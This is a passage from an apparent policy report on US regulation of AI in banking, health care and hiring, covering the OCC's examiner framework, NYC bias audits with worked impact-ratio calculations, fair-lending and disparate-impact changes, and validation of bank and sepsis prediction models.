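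Others have disagreed about whether examiners need anything new. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that a group of state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction. In October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that these could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). This request bears more on the five questions than the argument over scope does, since adding generative AI to the guidance would give banks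 a test method but would not let examiners fault a bank for ignoring it.

In April the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks the public for comments and imposes no rules. The law firm Orrick (2026) found the same plan in an OCC risk report in May, and in June The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described it as a plan. There was no sign of the request by early December 2026, almost eight months after the announcement.

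### The OCC's examiner framework and "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, for its own examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI. This could easily mislead readers, because in the technology industry the term usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds.

The new name, "Super Intelligence" (SI), comes from the September 2026 executive order on terminology, which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers federal agencies' websites, reports, policy documents and letters, but does not change statutes. SI has the same definition that US law already gives artificial intelligence, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers machine-based systems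 that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

So far, the renaming has not changed which systems any rule covers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, which put the deadline at the end of November. A different definition could change the scope of every document that relies on the term. The OCC has already broadened the term slightly in a footnote, which adds the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technologies to the technologies themselves. An examiner can hardly use promise and potential to decide whether a particular system is covered.

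For now, the main effect is confusion. Giella found both terms on several departments' websites, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A compliance officer who searches federal documents for "AI" may miss the OCC's framework.

The framework's sixteen components fall into six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Two components, human control and cybersecurity, appear under two pillars each.

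| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is unfit | Risk classification |
| Control | What could prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human control, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance, human control, performance monitoring, reporting |
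| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls work | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit |

The component on model risk management partly fills the gap that the April footnote left. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some of the principles for conventional models may also be useful for generative and agentic AI, but a bank may need to adapt how often, how widely and how independently it checks a system. The reasons include outputs that vary between runs and models that suppliers update continuously.

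The component that covers a system's purpose comes closest to describing evidence. Before deploying a system, a bank may record what the system is and isn't for, who can start it, which data it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must step in or suspend it. An outsider could check a running system against this record. But Morrison Foerster's summary uses the word "may" here, as it does for most of what it describes.

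The OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to use it even to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners "may" use it, and should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster nevertheless advises that it shows what examiners may consider, so a sensible bank will probably read it. On the five questions, the framework mostly helps the outside checker decide what to ask, and does not require a bank to have an answer ready.

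### A payments agent and a drafting tool

The new part of the OCC's framework is how it ranks systems. A bank may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (how much authority to act the bank hands over) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

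Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent pays any supplier invoice under $10,000 with a number it has not processed before. One night a supplier's computer resends 300 old invoices with new numbers. The agent follows its rules and pays them all again, at an average of $4,000 each. By morning the bank has sent out $1.2 million that it must ask the supplier to return. Now suppose the drafting tool, a large language model, includes a fabricated figure in a memo. If the employee who asked for the memo notices, correcting the figure takes a few minutes.

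| | Payments agent | Drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A few fixed rules | A large language model |
| What it can do alone | Send money | Write text for an employee |
| Human check before it takes effect | None | The employee reads the draft |
| April model guidance | Outside, because it is rule-based and an agent | Outside, because it is generative |
| OCC examiner framework | Likely to get closer attention | Likely to get lighter attention |

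Both systems fall outside the April guidance, so it does not distinguish between them. Including generative AI would not have helped much, because the guidance would then have covered the drafting tool but still not the payments agent, which is rule-based software.

Under the OCC's approach, a system's rank can also change when its software does not. The drafting tool becomes much more consequential if the bank lets it email loan refusals to customers without review. The payments agent becomes less consequential if it can only propose payments for a clerk to approve, provided that the clerk actually reviews them. Permissions are fairly easy to check because they are settings in a computer system, but consequences are harder because somebody has to imagine the failure in advance. A bank that had never thought of re-sent invoices might have put the agent in a low tier.

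The OCC's list of relevant factors is also long. Morrison Foerster's summary includes whether a decision can be reversed, its effect on customers and the bank's finances, the sensitivity of the data, how explainable the system is, and how it depends on other systems. These factors can conflict. For example, a tool that reads highly sensitive data but only sorts it into folders is risky by one factor and harmless by another. The OCC calls its tiering method illustrative, so examiners and banks can weigh the factors differently.

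### Decision support software in health care

In health care, a different kind of boundary decides which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews. The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress took some decision support software out of the legal definition. This is software that helps a health professional to decide on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. To be exempt, it has to meet four conditions:

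- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, and not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

A program that suggests a drug based on a patient's record and shows the doctor the guideline and test results behind the suggestion could meet all four. A program that looks for tumours on a chest scan fails because it analyses an image, even if it shows the doctor the basis for its findings. Exempt software does not have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, including any review before sale and any evidence of performance that such a review would have required.

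The FDA loosened its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single specific recommendation rather than a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Developers had a fair complaint about the old position, which gave them a reason to pad a list with options that no competent doctor would choose. But the software is still legally a device, and because the change rests on enforcement discretion, the FDA could change its policy again without legislation.

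The condition on independent review is the weak point, because it concerns what the developer intends the doctor to be able to do. A doctor with forty patients to see may still accept the suggestion without opening the guideline. The sources a language model displays may also not be what produced its answer, so a doctor could check them, find them sound, and still not know why the model recommended the drug.

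The exemption also does not depend directly on how much harm a wrong recommendation could do. The same four conditions apply to a suggestion about a mild rash and one about a cancer drug. Congress did allow the FDA to bring exempt software back under device rules, but the agency must first find that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and issue an order. This puts the burden on the FDA, which may know little about a product it never reviewed.

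### Scope by technology, use or consequence

The bank guidance, the FDA exemption and the OCC's framework each set their boundaries mainly on a different basis, but none relies on only one. For example, the FDA exemption's condition on medical images concerns the type of data rather than the use.

| Basis | Example | What decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Model guidance of April 2026 | How the system works | A harmful system can be outside |
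| Use | FDA exemption | What the software is for and who relies on it | Actual use can differ from intended use |
| Consequence | OCC examiner framework | What a failure could do and what the system may do alone | Someone has to judge this in advance |

A boundary based on technology is the easiest to apply, since most people could agree on whether a chatbot is generative. It also becomes outdated fastest, because suppliers keep adding generative features to older products. A boundary based on use works better as technology changes, but it gives developers a reason to describe their products in ways that avoid the requirements. New York City's hiring law has this kind of boundary, since its coverage depends partly on how much weight an employer gives to a tool's output. The stages in the FS AI RMF also depend on use, but they classify the whole institution rather than the individual system.

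Consequence is the best of the three bases for deciding how much checking a system needs, because the checking is meant to prevent harm. But it works poorly for an exemption that people can dispute in court, because two careful examiners may judge the same system differently. A regulator could list a few consequences that always bring a system within the rules, such as moving customers' money or refusing a loan, and leave the rest to judgment.

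The order of the steps also matters. The April guidance calls for more rigorous oversight of models that affect large portfolios or serve important purposes, but only once a system counts as a model. A generative system that approved mortgages would therefore be outside the guidance, however many it approved. If the agencies considered consequences first, that system would be covered. They could then choose a test that suits the technology, such as comparing credit scores with later defaults or running a language model repeatedly on sample applications.

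## Fairness

The last of the AI RMF's seven characteristics is "fair, with harmful bias managed". Under the matching subcategory, Measure 2.11, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. NIST cautioned that reducing bias does not necessarily make a system fair. For example, a system's predictions may be balanced across demographic groups while people with disabilities still cannot use it. The part of the commitment that covers measurable differences between groups is therefore much easier to test than the rest.

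Sector rules mostly deal with the narrow part of fairness. The clearest test is in a New York City law on hiring, one of the laws that PEAT's framework leaves employers to identify themselves.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers and employment agencies may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish the results and notify candidates. The law covers jobs located at least part-time at an office in the city, and remote jobs associated with such an office. It applies to screening as well as final decisions, so a tool that only decides who gets an interview needs an audit.

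The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets two conditions for which tools count. The first is that the tool produces a prediction or classification, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone, and that a computer at least partly determined the inputs and their relative importance. The second is that the employer uses that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

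An employer can avoid the second condition fairly easily by giving a tool's score and an interview equal weight. The tool then needs no audit, because its score does not outweigh the interview. The law also does not cover software that only transcribes interviews. It is less clear whether it covers a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant, since a paragraph is not obviously a score or a classification.

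The auditor must not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool. The auditor also must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it takes place.

Auditors must use records from real use of the tool if there are enough of them. These can come from several employers, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the pooled employers need not be hiring for the same kind of job. The average can therefore hide one employer's poor results. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead.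 The city has not defined that phrase or set requirements for the test data.

The employer then posts a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. The summary also includes the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know, because auditors are not allowed to infer these. It must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

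### How the impact ratio works

For a tool that selects people, the auditor makes two calculations:

- selection rate = people in the group who move forward ÷ people in the group who applied
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. A smaller employer with a tenth as many applicants could get the same ratio.

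| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger employer | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| Smaller employer | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The last column shows how easily chance could have produced the gap. It divides the difference between the two rates by the difference that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

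Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. At the larger employer, p is 180 ÷ 700, or 0.257, so z is 0.10 ÷ 0.033, or about 3.0. If the tool were equally likely to select men and women, a gap this large in either direction would occur about three times in a thousand at the larger employer and about one time in three at the smaller one. Replacing two of the selected men with women would put women ahead at the smaller employer, while the larger employer would have to replace eighteen. The city requires the ratio and the numbers of applicants but no significance test, so readers must calculate z themselves.

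Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the city's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

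This formula can miss differences among the highest scorers, from whom employers usually choose. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

Auditors calculate the ratios separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. They may leave out a category with less than 2% of the data, but the summary must include their reason and that category's numbers and rate.

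### The four-fifths rule

The city took its approach from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which were adopted in 1978 by federal agencies including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule (recent official text in EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in the example, 0.67, is well below that threshold. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the same approach might apply to AI hiring tools.

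In EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, the agencies call the 80% threshold a "rule of thumb" that keeps their attention on serious discrepancies. They never meant it to be a legal definition of discrimination. They preferred it to a significance test as the main measure because such tests often fail to confirm even large real differences when an employer selects few people.

The agencies also give examples where the four-fifths rule gives the wrong result. If an employer selects three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.67, but four selections are too few to support a finding of adverse impact. In the second example, rejecting everyone with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, yet Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be rejected.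 The agencies would still treat this as adverse impact because the figures come from a large national sample.

New York City adopted the ratio in Local Law 144, but not the 80% line. The law requires no particular action after a bad result, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection refers employers to federal, state and city anti-discrimination laws to decide what to do. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it may be breaking another law.

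A fixed limit of 0.80 would have been easy to apply but often wrong. In the city's illustrative figures for a CV-screening tool, it would have flagged only Native American women, whose ratio is 0.789. But there are just 17 women in that group, z is about 0.9, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The limit would have cleared Black men, whose ratio is 0.806, even though the evidence of a real difference is much stronger for them, with 226 men in the group and a z of about 2.5.

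### What the ratio leaves out

The audit covers sex and race or ethnicity but not age or disability, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could have perfect ratios. The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* warned that hiring software may disadvantage people with disabilities and that employers may break the law as a result.

A ratio for disability would not help much even if the city required one, because many applicants do not disclose a disability and the barriers differ from person to person. A deaf applicant and an applicant with a tremor may both do badly on a timed video test, for different reasons. Each needs another way to show that they can do the job, which is why PEAT's framework emphasises accommodations. New York employers must tell candidates how to request an accommodation or a different selection process "if available",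 but the city's rule does not require them to offer a different process.

The ratio also doesn't show whether a tool measures anything relevant to the job. The auditor of the "culture fit" tool only has to count who scored above the median, and doesn't have to check whether those people turned out to be better employees. Under the federal guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact has to validate it, for instance by showing that scores predict job performance, and look for alternatives that would work nearly as well with less impact.

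A tool can also select two groups at equal rates but be less accurate for one of them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group are qualified. The tool selects 30 men, all qualified, and 30 women, only 15 of them qualified. The impact ratio is 1.00, but a qualified man had a 60% chance of selection and a qualified woman had a 30% chance. To detect this, an employer would need a separate measure of who was qualified, which employers seldom have for the people they reject.

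Finally, the calculation includes only people who applied, so if software shows a job advertisement mostly to men, the women who never saw it are not in the data. The law does not cover tools that search CV databases, contact potential candidates or invite applications.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act is the main federal law on job discrimination. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has read it to cover disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination, and in 1991 Congress wrote the procedure for disparate-impact claims into the statute. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less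 impact.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end their use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further with *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues mainly that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it.

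The opinion lowers what an employer has to prove. It presumes that selection procedures are related to the job, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It also criticizes the burden of validation, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study that compares scores with job performance. The guidelines would have required an employer to have evidence for a "culture fit" score, but under the opinion a plausible explanation might be enough.

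The opinion does not bind the courts, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still face disparate-impact claims. The opinion also leaves some use for ratios, because it accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, and it does not address age discrimination. But the EEOC plans to withdraw its own interpretation of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027.

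New York's law does not depend on the four-fifths rule, but it takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC. In July, the EEOC proposed abolishing the reporting requirement (EEOC, 2026), and in December it voted 2–1 to do so (Hsu, 2026). Auditors can easily keep using the same categories, but the city defines them as the ones federal law requires employers to report, so it may have to amend its rule.

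### Fair-lending tests

Fair-lending tests under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act often begin with approval rates by group, like the New York audit. Federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about race except for mortgages, so lenders often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which the New York audit rules do not allow. Lenders also compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and repayment records to see whether a gap in approval rates remains.

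If a model produces a gap between groups, the lender can search for a less discriminatory alternative by building other versions of the model, for example by removing a variable or changing its weight, and comparing their accuracy and their effects on each group. In a hypothetical example, a bank's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70, and 3.0% of the money it lends goes into default. A version without one variable approves 60% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80, and 3.1% of the money goes into default.

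On $500 million of loans, the second version would mean another $500,000 in default. The search shows that cost, but no formula determines whether the bank should accept it. The Office of Legal Counsel's view of hiring would favour the original model, because it requires an alternative to be equally effective, including in cost. A regulator who thought a difference of a tenth of a percentage point was within the error of the estimate might favour the second version.

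The legal basis for such searches was the "effects test" in Regulation B, which implements the act. The test dated from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by a consumer law group. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule removing the test, effective 21 July. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement so that it could focus on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The OCC has also removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

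The CFPB's narrowing of disparate impact affects AI in particular, because a credit model can produce a large gap between groups without anyone intending it or leaving direct evidence. It also shows a weakness in the FS AI RMF. Objective GV-1.1.1 refers to "applicable" laws, so a bank's obligations under it can shrink without any change to its wording. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading. A bank concerned about this risk has good reason to keep searching for alternatives and to keep the records.

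### Section 1557 and patient care tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. It covers both characteristics that New York's audit omits. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024) applied the prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

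Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* points out that the definition includes paper flowcharts for deciding which patients to treat first, as well as software. A hospital therefore cannot avoid the duty by arguing that a tool is not AI. But the duty covers only tools that support clinical decisions, so it does not apply to a program that schedules cleaning staff.

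The focus on inputs makes the search manageable, since a hospital can ask a vendor which variables a tool uses. The hospital would find a kidney function formula that adjusts for race. It might miss a tool that ranks patients for extra care by past medical spending, even though people with poor access to doctors spend less and would appear healthier than they are. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the spending-based tool, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for it.

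The rule also sets no numerical standard for "reasonable efforts." One hospital could compare error rates by race and sex for every tool it finds, and another could send its vendors a questionnaire. The rule specifies no calculation for determining which had done enough.

The duty took effect on 1 May 2025. The American College of Radiology observed that changing priorities, a reorganisation of the department and the removal of online compliance resources had made future enforcement less clear. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the rest of the rule remained in force, including the duty on patient care tools.

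### Bias in open-ended text

Selection rates are of little use for testing a chatbot, because it does not select anyone. The Generative AI Profile suggests other ways to test for bias under Measure 2.11. Developers can run benchmarks, standard sets of questions designed to reveal stereotypes or hateful content. They can also compare how well a system serves different groups, give it prompts that differ only in a detail such as a person's name, or have people label a sample of its real outputs. If the system's text feeds into a decision such as hiring, the profile recommends applying ordinary fairness measures to that decision.

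Testers can compare how a chatbot treats different groups by sending it pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and counting differences in the replies. Suppose a tester sends a bank's chatbot 500 pairs of questions about loans, identical except for the customer's name. Graders who cannot see the names record whether each reply mentions the cheapest loan. If 400 replies to one set of names mention it and 350 replies to the other set do, the rates are 80% and 70%, and the ratio is 0.88. The test is quite convincing about mentions of the cheapest loan, because only the name changed. But the graders would miss a difference in politeness, or in how often the bot discouraged people from applying, unless the tester had thought to check for it.

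The profile also suggests examining the training data for gaps and proxies, and documenting the limits of any benchmark. These suggestions are much more specific than the AI RMF. Even so, two developers could both follow the profile, choose different benchmarks, and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### A narrow number or a broad promise

The table applies the five questions to each sector's treatment of unequal effects.

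| | New York City audit | Federal lending rule since July 2026 | Section 1557 tool duty | Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Employer or agency | Lender, for intentional discrimination only | Hospital or other covered organisation | Suggested roles |
| Required evidence | Published rates and ratios | None | No particular record | Suggested only |
| Test method | Set formulas | None | None | Several to choose from |
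| Pass mark | None | None | None | None |
| Outside checker | Auditor, and the city if there is no audit | None at the bureau | HHS | None |
| Does the commitment survive? | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the narrowest of the four remains. The case for it is that a rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain a published ratio of 0.67, compare it with last year's, or take it to a lawyer, but could do none of this with a bare promise to manage harmful bias.

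The objection is that people may try to improve the ratio without reducing the bias. In the example with 400 men and 300 women, interviewing twelve more women would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.80, even if none of them had a real chance of getting the job. An employer might also announce that its tool "passed" an audit, although no tool can fail it.

The Office of Legal Counsel worries about a different distortion, citing New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white candidates did better than others. Employers do respond to numbers this way, but the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven in 2009 because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for keeping the results. The law therefore already limited this response without giving up the comparison of results across groups.

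The ratio is useful, but the main problem with New York's law is that a low ratio doesn't require any further steps. Under the 1978 guidelines, a low ratio prompted an inquiry into whether the test predicted job performance and whether a fairer one was available. The city adopted only the ratio, and the federal government is now dismantling the rest. The city could restore part of that inquiry without setting a pass mark. It could require employers with a large and statistically significant gap to publish the alternatives they considered and their evidence that the tool predicts job performance. Reporting ratios for final hires as well as for the automated stage would also show whether those twelve extra interviews led to any jobs.

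## Performance testing before and after deployment

A tool that scored job applicants at random would probably do well in New York City's bias audit, because random scores don't favour any group, but it would be useless for choosing staff. The AI RMF covers this problem under "valid and reliable", the characteristic NIST treats as the base for the other six.

An organisation following the AI RMF should demonstrate that its system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results hold outside the conditions in which it developed the system (Measure 2.5). It should also test the system in conditions similar to real use (Measure 2.3) and monitor it in production (Measure 2.4). But the AI RMF does not specify what counts as a demonstration, so a vendor with one good result on its own data and a hospital that tested the same product on 10,000 of its own patients could both say they had met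 Measure 2.5.

### The validation method for bank models

SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* that bank regulators at the Federal Reserve and OCC issued in 2011, described in some detail what such a demonstration involves. It centres on model validation, in which people independent of a model's builders check that the model is sound and performs as intended. The guidance applies to models a bank buys as well as those it builds.

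Suppose a bank has a new model that estimates each borrower's chance of default within a year. Validators first assess its conceptual soundness. They review why the builders chose these variables and this method, compare them with alternatives, and check whether the data resemble the bank's actual borrowers. They change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes by a sensible amount. If an extra $100 of annual income doubled the estimated chance of default, the model would be unstable. They also try extreme inputs to find where the model stops working.

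Once the bank starts using the model, staff begin ongoing monitoring. They check that the incoming data are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They compare the model's estimates with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's score. They also track overrides, the cases in which a loan officer rejects the model's answer. If officers often overrule the model and usually prove right, it probably needs revision.

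The third element, outcomes analysis, compares the model's forecasts with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses a period that the builders did not use to develop the model. If the model predicts that 3% of 10,000 new borrowers will default within a year, the bank should expect about 300 defaults. Chance alone would typically move that number by

√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17

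so about 95 times in 100 the result would be between 267 and 333. If 360 borrowers default, the bank has to look for a cause, such as a variable that the builders left out. This calculation treats defaults as independent. They aren't quite, since one factory closure can ruin many borrowers at once, so a careful bank would allow a wider range.

Testing doesn't help if the bank ignores the findings, so the Federal Reserve and OCC built their method around "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. Validators should generally have no stake in whether the model passes. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight constraints until it has fixed them. To judge whether validators have real influence, the regulators suggested looking for cases in which the bank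 changed a model because of their work.

The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), calls for a review of every model at least once a year. It also calls for adjustment or redevelopment when outcomes consistently fall outside the bank's "predetermined thresholds of acceptability". (The Federal Reserve's 2026 replacement leaves the frequency of validation to the bank.)

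The 2011 guidance thus specified a responsible party, a set of records and a test method for "valid and reliable". Each bank set its own pass mark, as organisations set their own risk tolerance under the AI RMF, but a bank that sets its limit in advance cannot easily decide afterwards that 360 defaults were acceptable. The guidance was not law, but it kept the commitment, and supervisors used the same text to assess banks.

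### Why repeated outcomes matter

The method works well for loans because defaults are clearly defined, happen within a known time, occur many times a year and appear in the bank's records whatever the model predicted.

The number of outcomes matters most. A small lender with 200 loans and the same 3% forecast should expect six defaults, but anything from about two to ten would be unremarkable. Its true default rate could be 5%, two-thirds higher than the forecast, and one year's results might not reveal it. The Federal Reserve told banks with this little data to pay more attention to the model's limitations and to inform senior management of them.

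Trading models produce outcomes faster. A bank may forecast a loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100, or two to three days in a 250-day trading year. Ten such days would count against the model. The regulators also wanted banks to check for clusters, because three bad days in one week can mean a model reacts too slowly to a falling market, even if the yearly total is as expected.

Long-term forecasts are harder to test because their outcomes take years to observe. Banks can use early warnings, such as payments missed in the first few months, but the Federal Reserve and OCC did not accept these as a substitute for back-testing. Even after waiting to see which borrowers repaid, a bank can't observe whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

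### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals use prediction models similar to credit models. Hundreds of hospitals used a model sold by Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, to score each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment helps.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues, 2021) retrospectively tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

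The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.0. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

At the alert threshold they studied, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. The rest follows by arithmetic:

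- cases found = 2,552 − 1,709 = 843
- sensitivity (the share of cases found) = 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%
- share of alerts that were true = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%

Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the true alerts added little, because doctors were already treating the patient. The model found only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

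The gap between the two AUCs came largely from different definitions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria and ignored scores that came after doctors had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. Without an agreed test method, a developer and a hospital can both test the same product carefully and publish very different results.

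Later evidence mostly supports the Michigan result. A 2026 review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65. Developers' figures are sometimes closer to external results, as with Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, for which Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 and the pooled AUC was 0.70.

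### Local validation and drift

Local validation means testing a model on the patients of the hospital that will use it. It matters partly because the share of alerts that are true depends on how common the condition is. In the Michigan data, the sepsis model found 33% of cases and raised false alerts in 17% of the other stays. With the same rates at a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, 10,000 stays would produce 66 true alerts and about 1,670 false ones, so only 4% of the alerts would be true.

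Performance also varies between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that, across nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where patients had more sepsis, more cancer and more conditions at once. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It outperformed the original in all four. The table below gives the results when each system sets its alert threshold to find 60% of sepsis cases.

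| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold (score out of 100) | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

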